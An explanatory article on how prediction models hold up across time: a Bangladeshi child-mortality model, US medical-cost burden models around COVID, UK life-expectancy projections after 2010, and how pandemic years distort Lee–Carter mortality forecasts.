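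Much of the difference between 5.6 and 7.6 has nothing to do with how well the model ranks children. The number needed to screen is the share of children followed up, divided by the product of the share of deaths found and the death rate. For the pooled split this gives:

0.10 / (0.473 × 0.0380) = 5.6

If only the death rate changed, to its 2022 value of 3.08%, a screening programme would contact 6.9 families for each death found. The lower death rate therefore explains about two thirds of the increase in this number, and the rest comes from the model finding a smaller share of the deaths (42.8% instead of 47.3%). The death rate was 4.3% in the births used for fitting and 3.1% in the 2022 test, a label shift in the loose sense of a change in P(Y). When child deaths become rarer, a screening programme has to contact more families for each death it finds, even if its model performs as well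 as before.

A real programme would probably do worse than 7.6. In the Bangladeshi data, 71% of the deaths occurred in the first 28 days of life, and some inputs, such as size at birth, are available only after delivery, so health workers would have very little time to act. Household wealth is measured at the interview, which may take place years after the birth. The deaths "found" here had already happened to children with a high predicted risk, and the data cannot show how many a visit would have prevented.

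The outcome is also incomplete, because most children in the test were under five at the interview and the data count a living three-month-old as a survivor. When the researchers kept only survivors who were at least two years old, the AUROC fell from 0.730 to 0.706. With a minimum age of four, it was 0.662, though only 901 survivors remained.

### Who was in the test set

The temporal holdout scored below the pooled split and above the split within 2022. Most of these differences disappeared when Fahim and colleagues compared the networks on births that appeared in both test sets, so the scores are weak evidence that the pooled network had learned from later years' data or that the 2022 network had too little data.

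The temporal test covers the whole 2022 round, so it includes all 2,308 test births from the split within 2022. On those births, the AUROCs of the two networks differed by only 0.011 (95% interval −0.065 to +0.041). The network fitted to 2022 scored 0.669 on them, so the one fitted to 2011 and 2014 must have scored between about 0.66 and 0.68, compared with 0.730 on the full round. The 2,308 births were a random fifth of that round, so the lower score must be due to chance. They include only 71 deaths, and an AUROC based on so few can easily be off by 0.06.

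Fahim and colleagues prefer a different explanation, that the link between family circumstances and child deaths had weakened by 2022. They infer this from repeating the single-round split on the older surveys, which gave an AUROC of 0.768 for 2011 and 0.753 for 2014. The link may have weakened, but that cannot explain why one 2022 test scored lower than another, because a weaker link would also have lowered the temporal result, which uses the same round. The evidence for a weaker link is also limited, because the 95% intervals for the older rounds (0.704 to 0.826, and 0.673 to 0.831) both include 0.730.

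The regional results partly support the idea. In Dhaka, the wealthiest of the country's eight divisions, the AUROC was 0.667, compared with 0.753 in Sylhet, which had the highest death rate. Fahim and colleagues suggest that as poverty falls, more of the remaining deaths come from causes a household survey cannot capture, such as birth asphyxia. But Rajshahi, the third-wealthiest division, had the highest AUROC, 0.756. With eight divisions, the correlation between wealth and AUROC (−0.63) could be due to chance, and the researchers treat it as a hypothesis.

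The comparison between the pooled split and the temporal holdout is more informative because their test sets share 2,387 births, all from 2022. The pooled network was trained on about 9,000 other births from the 2022 round and most of the 2017 round, while the temporal network was trained on nothing later than 2014. Their AUROCs on the shared births differed by 0.006 (95% interval −0.012 to +0.022), so training on newer data, even from the test year, made almost no difference.

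The pooled split's advantage must therefore come mainly from the other 4,406 births in its test set, which date from the earlier rounds. Deaths in those rounds may have been easier to predict. Mixing the rounds can also raise the score by itself, because death was about one and a half times as common in the 2011 data as in the 2022 data. Any input correlated with the year, such as whether the mother gave birth in a hospital, helps the model rank a child from 2011 above a child from 2022. This doesn't help a health worker judge which of two children born in the same year is at higher risk.

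The random split overstated the model's performance by 0.045, but almost none of this came from leaked information. The life-expectancy tables are different, because a random split there puts the same country in both the training and test sets. The main problem with the surveys is that a score pooled over children from 2011 to 2022 does not show how well the model predicts for children in 2022. Reporting the score separately for each survey round would have revealed most of the overstatement without refitting the model.

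Given this result, a lower score on a temporal holdout is not enough to show that a model has gone stale, because the later population may be harder for any model to predict. A study must also show that a model fitted to recent data does better on the same people. Studies of hospital models that seem to decay over the years need the same comparison.

The Bangladeshi network probably stayed accurate because it relied mostly on biological risk factors. Without the 12 inputs on pregnancy and birth history, such as birth order and the interval between births, its AUROC on 2022 data fell from 0.730 to 0.638. Without the 10 inputs on the mother and household, it fell only to 0.716. The danger of very short gaps between births is unlikely to have changed much in a decade.

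### Recalibrating on 2017

The models' raw probabilities were far too high. Only about 4% of the children had died, so the researchers made each death count for more during fitting, to stop the models from treating every child as a survivor. This inflates the predicted risks. To correct them, the researchers used Platt scaling, which converts a model's raw score s into a new risk:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bs))

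They estimated the numbers a and b from the 2017 births. As long as b is positive, the ranking of the children and the number needed to screen stay the same.

The researchers measured the effect with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), so lower is better. For a child with a predicted risk of 10%, the squared difference is 0.01 if they survive and 0.81 if they die. On the 2022 births, recalibration cut the Brier score to 0.029 for all three models, from 0.151 for the neural network, 0.181 for XGBoost and 0.158 for logistic regression.

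The large improvement comes mostly from undoing the weighting of deaths during fitting, so it shows little about temporal shift. When an outcome is rare, almost any sensible forecast has a low Brier score. Giving every child in 2022 the same risk of 3.08% would score 0.0298, and the recalibrated models were only a few per cent better than that.

The Brier score is also insensitive to the most important error here, a wrong overall death rate. The death rate was 4.0% in the 2017 data and 3.1% in 2022. If the mix of families had stayed the same, a model recalibrated to 2017 would have predicted about 460 deaths in the 2022 sample, 30% more than the 355 that occurred. Improvements in the inputs, such as longer schooling, would have made the overestimate smaller. Yet giving every child in the 2022 sample the 2017 rate would produce a Brier score of 0.0299, just 0.0001 worse than using the 2022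 rate. Fahim and colleagues describe the recalibrated risks as calibrated, based on the Brier scores and a plot of predicted against observed risk. The ratio of observed to expected deaths would have been a more sensitive check.

### Medical bills before and after the pandemic

The Bangladeshi rounds span a long, fairly steady decline in deaths. Kresin, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Became Financially Vulnerable After COVID-19?*, instead tested models across a sudden shock. Their data covered 27,682 people from 2019 and 27,308 from 2021 in the US Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, a national survey of health spending and insurance. The models predicted who had a high financial burden, defined as spending more than 10% of family income out of pocket on health care. About 3.7% of the people had a burden that high.

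| Fitted to | Tested on | AUROC | Share of burdened people flagged | People flagged per burdened person found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2019 | 0.863 | 51.3% | 4.8 |
| 2021 | 2021 | 0.862 | 44.3% | 4.5 |
| 2019 | 2021 | 0.846 | 43.6% | 4.7 |

The 2019 model flagged 51.3% of burdened people in 2019 and 43.6% in 2021. A model fitted to 2021 flagged only 44.3% in 2021, so nearly all of the drop came from 2021 being a harder year at the chosen threshold. The older model's age lowered its AUROC by 0.016. Kresin and colleagues conclude that the main predictors were relatively stable through the pandemic. They do not report a comparison of the two models on identical people, which would be useful given the Bangladeshi result.

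Much of the stability may come from the choice of inputs. The researchers left out family income and out-of-pocket spending because the outcome is calculated from them. They kept poverty category, a banded version of family income relative to the poverty line, and same-year spending on prescription drugs. These were the two most important inputs for both tree-based models. People with low incomes and large drug bills are likely to spend more than 10% of their income out of pocket in any economy, much as countries with high adult mortality have low life expectancy in any year. Both inputs are known only once the year is over, so the 2019 model could not have been used to identify in advance who would exceed that threshold in 2021. A harder test would have been to predict the 2021 burden from 2020 data.

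### When the survey itself changes

A temporal holdout relies on the later survey measuring the same things in the same way. The 2022 Bangladeshi survey differed from earlier rounds in at least two ways that affect the models.

Interviewers in 2022 used two questionnaires. According to the report on that round by the DHS Program, which supports the surveys, 30 of the 45 households selected in each area received the full version and the other 15 received a short version. The short version covered only the woman's background and birth history, with no questions on antenatal care or place of delivery. The full version covered about 8,600 living children under five, so the 11,538 births in the study almost certainly include many from the short version.

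Fahim and colleagues filled in missing values with the median from the fitting data, which for a yes-or-no input is the more common answer. The share of births that took place in a health facility rose from 19% in the 2007 survey to 65% in the 2022 survey. If most births were still at home in 2011 and 2014, this method would have recorded every 2022 birth with a missing answer as a home birth, though most probably were not. Removing the four health-care inputs raised the network's AUROC on the 2022 data slightly, from 0.730 to 0.737, as would be expected if those inputs had become unreliable. Fahim and colleagues suggest other causes, including changes in health services between surveys, and the data are not enough to separate these from the change in the questionnaire.

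The number of administrative divisions also changed, from seven in the World Bank's catalogue entry for the 2014 survey to eight by 2022. Division is one of the inputs, and a model fitted to the older rounds has no training data labelled Mymensingh, the new division, unless someone reassigns the old records.

The 2022 round, like the earlier rounds, drew its sample from a list of areas prepared for the 2011 census, according to the DHS Program's report and the World Bank's *Demographic and Health Survey 2022* (2024). Fahim and colleagues mistakenly state that it used the 2022 census. Staff did make a new list of households in each selected area in 2022, so the families were current. The shared list of areas makes it more likely than Fahim and colleagues assumed that the same villages supplied births to both the fitting data and the test data. They acknowledge that such overlap would inflate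 the temporal score and that they cannot measure it with the standard data files.

### The interruption of 2025

Models can be tested on later years only if someone collects the later data. In early 2025 the US government, the main funder of the DHS, cancelled a contract worth about $237 million for 2024 to 2029. Abdel Ghany (2026) reports in *Written evidence* to a committee of the British parliament that the decision affected about 60 planned surveys, including those under way in 25 countries. For several months the DHS website stayed online, but researchers could not request data for new projects.

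The programme now runs on a smaller scale. In July 2025 the Gates Foundation granted $39 million to ICF, the company that manages the surveys, and Bloomberg Philanthropies added $4 million. The money keeps the archive open and pays for finishing interrupted surveys in fewer than 15 priority countries. According to PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026), ICF had released six datasets in the six months to May 2026, and 15 surveys were in progress. As of August 2026, research on survey methods and training for national survey teams had stopped. The Gates grant ends in June 2028, and a United Nations task force plans to propose long-term arrangements in March 2027.

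The surveys are used for national statistics as well as for models of individual children. PRB reports that they supplied 16% of the under-five mortality data behind the UN's 2024 population estimates, and 57% of those data for the least developed countries. Where surveys stop, statisticians will have to rely more on projections of past trends.

Bangladesh's government and the US aid agency paid for the 2022 round, so the next round needs another source for the American share. If it is delayed, there will be no later births on which to test a child-mortality model fitted today, and the model's predicted risks will still reflect the 2022 death rate. A cheaper survey with different questions would allow a test, but the new questionnaire could itself cause a fall in accuracy. Running both versions in the same year, on separate samples of households, would show how much of the fall comes from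 the questionnaire.

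## UK life-expectancy projections after 2010

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) normally publishes new UK population projections every two years, based on assumptions about births, deaths and migration. A "2022-based" projection starts from the population in mid-2022. Ministers use the projected life expectancies to set plans for the State Pension age and for the demand for health and social care, according to *Calibrating tomorrow* (2026), a paper by the Government Actuary's Department. The state has also promised public-service pensions worth about £1.3 trillion, and a small change in assumed death rates can shift that figure by billions of pounds.

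Official UK projections began in 1955. Each round was published before the outcomes were known, so together they amount to a rolling-origin test of real forecasts. Few machine-learning models have been tested this way.

### How ONS projects death rates

ONS projects a death rate for each age and sex and calculates life expectancy from those rates. Its projections use the mortality improvement, the percentage by which the death rate at a given age falls in a year. If 2.00% of 75-year-old men die in one year and 1.97% in the next, the improvement is 1.5%.

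Until the 2020-based round, ONS estimated the recent rate of improvement in mortality at each age and assumed that it would move to a long-term rate over 25 years and then stay there. ONS set the long-term rate with expert advice, and from the 2010-based round onwards it was 1.2% a year at most ages. In a paper proposing a new method, ONS (2023) described the old one as labour-intensive and said it was so sensitive to recent data that the projections changed a lot between rounds.

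For the 2022-based round, ONS (2025) switched to an age-period-cohort model, which separates three effects on death rates. The age effect is the usual yearly improvement at a given age, such as the average for 70-year-old women since 1973. The period effect is whatever raised or lowered death rates in one calendar year, such as a pandemic. The cohort effect is shared by people born in the same year. Britons born between 1924 and 1938, known to demographers as the "golden cohort", saw faster improvements for decades than the generations on either side. Age and year of birth together determine the calendar year, so statisticians have to add constraints to tell the three effects apart.

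ONS sets future period effects to zero instead of forecasting them. In the first years of a projection, mortality improvement comes almost entirely from the age and cohort effects. The projection is halfway to the long-term rate of improvement by the ninth year, and from the 25th year only the long-term rate applies. ONS lowered that rate to 1.1% in the 2022-based round. The rate applies up to age 90 and then falls to zero by age 110.

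ONS fits the model to a rolling 50-year window, 1973 to 2022 in that round, and weights every year equally. It previously used data from 1961 onwards. Its expert panel advised that older data may be of lower quality and a poor guide to the future.

### Period and cohort life expectancy

Period life expectancy, the measure in the national statistics tables described earlier, assumes that one year's death rates will stay constant. Cohort life expectancy follows people born in the same year and uses the death rates projected for each later year of their lives. ONS's *Past and projected period and cohort life tables* (2026) illustrates the difference with twins, a woman and a man aged 26 in 2026. Under the death rates of 2026, she would live another 58.0 years and he another 54.3. With projected improvements in death rates, the figures are 62.6 and 59.2 years.

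The gap between period and cohort life expectancy is wider for newborns. A girl born in 2024 had a period life expectancy of 83.3 years and a cohort life expectancy of 90.2. The extra 6.9 years come entirely from assumptions about future mortality, so cohort figures change much more than period figures when ONS revises those assumptions.

### Too low on average, too high since 2010

ONS (2025) compared its projections since 1971 with what happened and found that those made after 2010 had put life expectancy too high. The average projection, however, was too low, by 2.5 years for men and 1.5 years for women twenty years after the starting year.

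Both findings are correct because they describe different projection rounds. Only rounds that started by about 2002 have 20 years of outcomes, so the 20-year average includes no projections made after 2010. The rounds it includes came before or during a period of exceptional progress. From the 1990s, better prevention, effective drugs and quicker treatment sharply reduced deaths from heart disease, and *Calibrating tomorrow* reports that actuaries and statistical agencies repeatedly underestimated the gains, particularly for men.

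The average is also a mean error, so overestimates cancel underestimates. If one round is two years too low and another is two years too high, their mean error is zero, although both errors are large. The measure shows whether projections tend to be too high or too low over the long run, but it is a poor indicator of how large the next round's error might be.

### What 0.4 percentage points do in 25 years

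ONS estimates that death rates at ages 20 to 79 fell by about 0.8% a year in the 2010s. The difference from the assumed 1.2% looks small, but it compounds:

(1 − 0.012)²⁵ = 0.74

(1 − 0.008)²⁵ = 0.82

Mortality falls to 74% of its starting level in 25 years at the assumed rate of improvement, but only to 82% at the rate of the 2010s, which leaves death rates about 11% higher than projected.

This calculation isolates the effect of the long-term rate, which an ONS projection reaches only in year 25, so the early errors in projections made around 2010 probably came from their starting rates. According to ONS, mortality improvements at ages 20 to 79 averaged about 1.5% a year from 1980 to 2019. If they averaged 0.8% in the 2010s, they must have averaged about 1.7% over the previous three decades. A method that began with recent improvements would have started well above 1.2% and come down slowly,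 while actual improvement had already fallen below that rate.

### Successive cuts to the projections

ONS lowered its life-expectancy projections several times as the years of slow improvement accumulated. Each row of the table compares two rounds' projections of period life expectancy for the same future year.

| Year projected | Rounds compared | Change for men (years) | Change for women (years) |
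|---|---|---|---|
| 2043 | 2016-based to 2018-based | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| 2047 | 2020-based to 2022-based | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| 2049 | 2022-based to 2024-based | +0.1 | +0.1 |

The cut in the first row followed a similar one between the 2014-based and 2016-based rounds. ONS attributed the earlier cut partly to death rates in 2015 and 2016 that were higher than it had projected.

Projections of cohort life expectancy fell much further. The Health Foundation, a British health charity, reports in *Interpreting the latest life expectancy data* (2024) that life expectancy for people born in 2020 was projected at 93 years in the 2010-based round and 89 in the 2020-based round. The 2020-based figure is also lower than the 2002-based one. In the 2022-based round, the figures for children born in 2023 were 90.0 years for girls and 86.7 for boys. According to Healthcare Management's *ONS lowers life expectancy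 projections*, these are 5.5 and 5.6 years lower than the projections made in 2010.

The 2024-based figures, published in April and May 2026, changed cohort life expectancy for children born in 2049 by less than 0.1 years. ONS had kept the same long-term rate, and death rates in 2024 were close to those in its 2022-based projection except at the youngest and oldest ages. This is encouraging, but accuracy two years ahead is weak evidence that the projections for 2049 will be accurate.

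### How far below the old trend

Minton, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *How bad are life expectancy trends across the UK*, measured the slowdown directly by extending the earlier trend and comparing it with what happened from 2012 to 2018. They modelled life expectancy itself, whereas ONS and the widely used Lee–Carter model project death rates, from which life expectancy is calculated.

One projection of life expectancy in 2018 started from the 2011 figure and added seven random yearly changes. These were drawn from a normal distribution with the same average and spread as the yearly changes from 1990 to 2011. Repeating this 10,000 times gave a median projection and a range of plausible outcomes.

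The median projection of life expectancy for UK men in 2018 was 80.73 years, and the bottom of the projected range was 79.92. Actual life expectancy was 79.24 years, 1.49 below the median. For women it was 1.24 years below the median projection, also outside the range. The range allowed only for ordinary variation around a fixed average gain, not for a change in the average gain itself.

For 2018, repeating the 2011 life expectancy would have been more accurate than extrapolating the trend. The published medians imply a 2011 life expectancy of about 78.8 years for men and 82.7 for women. Using those values as the 2018 forecast would have been about 0.5 years too low for men and 0.2 for women. Over the 21 years up to 2011, the same method would have been nearly six years too low for men.

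Minton and colleagues also projected to 2028, so later outcomes can be added to the comparison. The gaps below were calculated from unrounded figures.

| Year | Men, actual | Men, 1990–2011 trend | Gap | Women, actual | Women, 1990–2011 trend | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 79.2 | 80.7 | 1.5 | 82.9 | 84.2 | 1.2 |
| 2022 | 79.0 | 81.9 | 2.9 | 82.9 | 85.0 | 2.1 |
| 2024 | 79.4 | 82.4 | 3.0 | 83.3 | 85.4 | 2.2 |

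The Health Foundation's own estimate of the gap in 2022 is larger, at 3.3 years for men and 2.5 for women, probably because it extended a steeper trend. Pandemic deaths account for part of the 2022 gap, but the gap had not closed by 2024, when death rates had largely returned to their pre-pandemic path.

### Long and short fitting periods

Minton and colleagues repeated their test with a longer fitting period, 1980 to 2011, which includes the slower gains of the 1980s. This reduced the UK gap in 2018 from 1.49 to 1.39 years for men and from 1.24 to 1.16 for women. The extra ten years made little difference because neither period included a slowdown like that of the 2010s.

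The choice matters more once the data include a few years of slow improvement. Suppose a forecaster in 2018 wanted to use Minton and colleagues' figures to predict UK life expectancy in 2024.

| Method | Men, 2024 | Women, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Add the average yearly gain of 1990–2011 | 80.9 | 84.2 |
| Add the average yearly gain of 2011–2018 | 79.6 | 83.1 |
| Repeat the 2018 value | 79.2 | 82.9 |
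| Actual | 79.4 | 83.3 |

Projecting from seven recent years would have predicted life expectancy in 2024 far better than projecting from two decades of older data. But this is a single test that spans a pandemic, and one bad winter can greatly change the average of a short fitting period. A trend fitted to 2014–2020 would have projected falling life expectancy.

ONS's new projection method relies on a longer period of past data. In January 2023, ONS compared it with the old method on the 2018-based and 2020-based rounds. The new model gave more stable projections but was less sensitive to the recent slowdown, and it projected higher life expectancy, especially for women. It also carried forward a strong advantage for the golden cohort, although that group's recent improvements had hardly differed from those of neighbouring cohorts.

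ONS added an option to give recent years more weight in its model, but chose equal weights in both rounds that have used it. Equal weights keep one unusual year from disrupting pension plans, but they make the projections slower to adjust to a lasting change. ONS also had to correct the model manually for Scotland in the 2022-based round, because it projected very rapid improvements for men born in the 1940s. These improvements disappeared when ONS reran the model with data to 2024.

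During the consultation on the new model, some users asked ONS to test it on past rounds. ONS (2023) declined, arguing that the task was complex and that neither method would have projected the slowdown after 2010. The second point is correct, but a retrospective test would still have shown how quickly each method adjusted once the slowdown was in the data, for example in 2014 or 2016. ONS's own comparison measured how much the two methods differed, so it could not show which was more accurate.

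### Why improvement slowed

Life expectancy in England rose by nearly three years per decade for a century, but between 2011 and 2019 it rose by only 0.7 years for men and 0.5 for women. *What is happening to life expectancy in England?* (2018, last updated July 2026), by the health think tank the King's Fund, gives several explanations.

Severe flu seasons are one possible explanation for UK life expectancy falling below its earlier trend. Deaths in England and Wales rose sharply in 2015, and life expectancy fell by 0.2 years for men and 0.3 for women. Flu can explain that dip, but UK men were already about 0.35 years below the old trend in 2013. Flu deaths had also been declining for many years, according to McCartney and Walsh's *Understanding changes to life expectancy and inequalities* (2025).

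Slower progress against heart disease is a more substantial explanation. *Calibrating tomorrow* argues that the rapid fall in deaths from heart disease and stroke stalled once doctors had achieved the easier gains in prevention and treatment. The same slowdown occurred in many high-income countries.

McCartney and Walsh instead regard austerity, the cuts to public spending and social security after the 2008 financial crisis, as the main cause. They point out that death rates improved more slowly for both sexes, at all ages and for almost every cause of death, and worsened in the poorest areas. An explanation based on one disease would need a separate cause for every other disease against which progress stalled at the same time. They accept that obesity contributed, citing estimates that it explains from 10% of the slowdown among men in Scotland to 35% among women in England.

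The widening gap between rich and poor areas fits their account. Between 2013–15 and 2022–24, men's life expectancy in the most deprived tenth of areas in England fell from 73.9 to 73.2 years, while in the least deprived tenth it rose from 83.1 to 83.6. But smoking and obesity are also more common in deprived areas, and the later figures include the pandemic's after-effects.

Comparisons between countries make it harder to attribute the slowdown to austerity. Life expectancy kept rising in Spain, Ireland and Greece, which cut spending severely, while its growth slowed in Sweden and Germany, which the King's Fund counts among countries without austerity. McCartney and Walsh reply that Germany did adopt austerity measures between 2012 and 2017, but this doesn't explain the other countries. The slowdown affected much of Europe and was greatest in the UK, so a mixture of shared and British causes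 seems most likely.

Some estimates of the harm depend on the projections. *Why were there 231 707 more deaths than expected in England* compares deaths between 2010 and 2018 with the number implied by the 2010-based projections. If those projections were too optimistic for reasons unrelated to government policy, the excess includes their error.

Projections depend on what caused the slowdown. If flu had been responsible, the old trend should have returned after a few mild winters. If the gains against heart disease were a one-time wave, a model fitted to a long period that includes the fast decades before 2010 will overestimate progress until another wave arrives. If spending cuts were responsible, later death rates depend partly on government decisions that past data cannot include. A forecaster in 2018 had the same death rates to work from whichever explanation was right.

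The latest ONS projections assume a partial recovery in the rate of improvement. Men's period life expectancy rises from 79.38 years in 2024 to 82.40 in 2049, and women's from 83.27 to 85.95, an annual gain of 0.12 years for men and 0.11 for women. From 2011 to 2018, men gained about 0.07 years annually and women 0.03, compared with 0.28 and 0.21 before 2011. Provisional figures for England in 2025 were the highest on record, at 80.0 years for men and 83.8 for women, but only 0.2 and 0.3 years above 2019.

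### The pandemic as a shock

A projection starts from the death rates of its base year, so an exceptional base year can affect every projected year after it. ONS calls such a year a "mortality shock" and has to judge how much of its effect to carry forward.

For its 2020-based projections, which still used the old method, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) adjusted mortality improvement rates between 2019 and 2024 for people aged 30 and over. The experts it consulted disagreed about how large the effects of the COVID-19 pandemic would be. The Government Actuary's Department's *2020-based population projections* explains that ONS averaged their views and assumed no lasting change in the rate of improvement.

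The new model can shrink the period effect of a shock over a chosen number of years. A 2023 example removed 50% of the 2020 shock in the first projected year, 75% by the second, 87.5% by the third and all of it by the fourth. For the 2022-based round, the expert panel advised treating 2020 and 2021 as shock years. ONS applied a much smaller recovery, spread over five years, and found it hardly changed projected life expectancy. ONS dropped the adjustment in the 2024-based round because death rates had generally returned to their earlier path.

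The panel also influences the long-term rate, which eventually replaces the model's output. Members answer a questionnaire, then meet to discuss trends, shocks and the four UK countries. ONS then sets the assumptions, the Government Actuary's Department reviews them, and a committee from the four countries approves them. For the 2022-based round, panel members suggested an average long-term rate of 1.1% for ages 20 to 89, and ONS adopted it. By then, improvement had been below the previous long-term rate for more than ten years. At the panel's meeting in November 2025, ONS found no strong reason to change the 1.1% rate.

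Expert judgement can account for a new drug or policy change that past death rates do not reflect. But it can be slow to adjust, and ONS makes changes only with strong justification, to keep successive rounds comparable.

### Populations that change after the count

A death rate is deaths divided by population, and the UK takes a full count of its population only once every ten years. Between censuses, ONS updates its population estimates using births, deaths and migration, and errors accumulate. After the 2021 census, it revised the estimates for the previous decade, a process called rebasing.

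ILC-UK's *2021 Census indicates little improvement in mortality in the last decade* reports that lower population estimates after the 2021 census raised measured death rates for the 2010s, most of all at the oldest ages. For example, 200 deaths in a group estimated at 1,000 people give a death rate of 20%. If a census shows that the group had only 950 people, the same 200 deaths give a rate of 21.1%.

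This is a measurement shift, and it affects the gaps in the table above. Minton and colleagues used estimates from before the 2021 census, whereas the 2022 and 2024 life expectancies use revised populations. Some of the apparent widening after 2018 may therefore have happened earlier.

Since 2020, ONS has also estimated migration mainly from administrative records instead of a survey of passengers at ports and airports. Migration has been the largest source of error in most projections of total population, and it also affects the denominator of death rates. ONS corrected its accuracy report in March 2026, recalculating the average errors.

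### Projections and forecasts

ONS says its projections are not forecasts. A forecast describes what will probably happen, whereas a projection describes what would happen if certain assumptions held. ONS does not try to predict future government policy or economic change. On this view, a projection can turn out wrong without containing a mistake, because its assumptions may not have held.

The distinction between projections and forecasts gives users limited protection. ONS chooses assumptions that it and its panel consider plausible, and for the 2022-based round the panel gave its own estimates of life expectancy in 2047. Pension planners use the principal projection as a central estimate. Comparing that projection with later outcomes is a fair test of the assumptions.

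ONS also publishes variants to show how much the results depend on the long-term rate of mortality improvement. In the 2024-based round, a rate of 0.5% gives girls born in 2024 an average lifespan of 87.1 years, and a rate of 1.9% gives them 94.0. ONS states that the two rates are not lower and upper limits. It lowered the high rate from 1.9% in the 2018-based round to 1.5% in the 2022-based round, then returned it to 1.9% in the 2024-based round. In 2023, users asked for probabilities for the variants, and ONS said it would develop better ways of explaining uncertainty instead of re-running old projections.

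## Mortality forecasts with pandemic years in the data

ONS asks an expert panel how much of a pandemic's effect to include in its projections. Many other forecasters, including insurers, use the Lee–Carter model, published in 1992. Anyone who refitted the model in 2021 had a pandemic year at the end of the data, where an unusual year affects the forecast most.

### The Lee–Carter model and its drift

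The model describes the death rate m(x,t) at age x in year t as

ln m(x,t) = a_x + b_x k_t + error

The term a_x sets the baseline level of mortality at each age. The term k_t is a single number for each year, shared by all ages, that falls as death rates fall. The term b_x measures how strongly the death rate at age x responds to k_t. If b_x is 0.015, a fall of 1 in k_t lowers the death rate at that age by about 1.5%. Many combinations of the three terms fit equally well, so statisticians add conventions, such as setting k_t to 0 in the first year.

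To forecast death rates at every age, a forecaster then only has to forecast k. The usual method is a random walk with drift:

k_t = k_(t−1) + d + e_t

Each value is the previous one plus a fixed drift d and a random change e_t, drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. The best estimate of d is the average yearly change over the fitting period, from year 1 to year T:

d = [(k_2 − k_1) + (k_3 − k_2) + … + (k_T − k_(T−1))] / (T − 1) = (k_T − k_1) / (T − 1)

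Every value of k between the first and last years appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel out. The forecast h years ahead, k_T + h × d, therefore depends only on k in the first and last years.

Suppose k falls from 0 in 1990 to −30 in 2019. The drift is −30/29, or −1.03 a year, so the forecast is −31.0 for 2020 and −30 − 11 × 30/29 = −41.4 for 2030. If a pandemic holds k at −26 in 2020 and the forecaster adds that year to the data, the drift becomes −26/30, or −0.87 a year, and the forecast for 2030 becomes −26 − 10 × 26/30 = −34.7.

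The 2020 shock of 5.0 raises the 2030 forecast by 6.7. Three quarters of that increase comes from the higher starting level, because the model treats the shock as permanent. The other quarter comes from the slower drift, which widens the gap slightly each year. At an age where b_x is 0.015, the death rate in 2020 was 7.8% above the old trend, and the new forecast for 2030 is 10.6% above the old one.

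If k had instead returned to its old trend in 2021, at −32.1, the drift would again be −1.03 and the 2030 forecast would be −41.4, the same as if 2020 had also been on trend.

### The effect of 2020 in nine countries

Schnürch, Kleinow and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of mortality shocks on modelling and insurance valuation*, measured how the 2020 death rates affected the Lee–Carter mortality model in nine European countries. They fitted the model to data from 1991–2020, then refitted it after replacing the 2020 death rates with those it would have forecast in 2019. The age-specific terms a_x and b_x hardly differed between the two versions, but the period index k for 2020 was higher in most populations with the actual rates.

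The researchers then priced two contracts. A 30-year annuity bought at 65 pays out each year the buyer is alive, so higher forecast death rates make it cheaper to provide. A 30-year life insurance policy bought at 35 pays out on death, so higher death rates make it more expensive. Including 2020 lowered the value of the annuity by up to 9%, for Polish men, and raised the value of the insurance by up to 29%, for Italian men. The changes were smallest in France, Germany and Sweden. With a second fitting method, which treats death counts as random, the largest change in the insurance value rose to 44%. A pension provider that relied on these forecasts would have set aside too little money if death rates recovered, as they generally had in the UK by 2024.

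The researchers also tested a scenario in which death rates returned to the expected level in 2021. The central forecasts then usually differed by at most 5%, as the drift formula implies, but the prediction intervals were up to 2.6 times as wide. Their width depends on how much k varies from one year to the next, and a shock followed by a recovery adds two large changes. In the example above, if ordinary changes have a standard deviation of 1, the jump in 2020 and the fall in 2021 raise the estimate to about 1.6. The effect lasts as long as those years stay in the data, so a model fitted in 2031 to the previous 30 years would still have wider intervals.

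### Ways of treating the pandemic years

Forecasters can change the data or the model, and each choice implies an assumption about the years after the shock. The table shows these choices for the example above, in which k was −30 in 2019 and −26 in 2020. The last two columns give forecasts of k made with data through 2020.

| Treatment of 2020 | Assumption about later years | 2022 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
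| Ordinary year | The higher level is permanent and improvement is slower | −27.7 | −34.7 |
| Leave it out | The old trend resumes at once, with no new shocks | −33.1 | −41.4 |
| Count the change into 2020 at half weight | The higher level is permanent and improvement slows a little | −27.9 | −35.5 |
| One-off jump | The shock ends after one year, but others may come | −33.1 | −41.4 |
| Jump that halves every year | The shock fades at a steady rate | −31.8 | −41.4 |
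| Extreme-value method | The higher level persists, improvement continues, and large shocks recur | −28.1 | −36.3 |

The last row shows the forecast before allowing for new shocks, and the jump rows assume that the model has identified the whole shock correctly.

The simplest choice is to leave the pandemic year out, either by deleting it, replacing it with the model's own forecast, or giving it a separate term that absorbs the shock. Schnürch and colleagues prove in an appendix that replacing the year with the model's own forecast does not change the central forecast. It does affect the intervals, because the replacement value lies exactly on the trend and makes past mortality look slightly less variable than it was.

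Down-weighting the change into 2020 removes little of the forecast error, because the forecast still starts from −26. Halving the weight moves the 2030 forecast only from −34.7 to −35.5, and a weight of zero moves it only to −36.3. To remove most of the error, a forecaster must also adjust the starting value, for example by using the median of the last three years. ONS's method, which shrinks a shock over several years, also adjusts the level.

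Chen and Cox (2009) proposed a one-off jump model, which adds a random jump in mortality that disappears the following year. The model uses the size of the change in mortality to estimate the probability that 2020 was a jump, so the forecaster does not have to decide. In *Accounting for COVID-19-type shocks in mortality modeling*, Schnürch, Kleinow and Wagner (2023) estimated this probability at 67% for Spain and 28% for Sweden, and their forecasts removed the jump in only those shares of simulated futures. The model assumes that a jump lasts one year, but the pandemic continued into 2021.

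A regime-switching model allows longer shocks. It assumes that mortality alternates between a calm state and a turbulent one, and it estimates the chance of moving from one to the other. In 2020, six of the nine countries moved into the turbulent state. However, the model's intervals can be so wide that they give planners little information.

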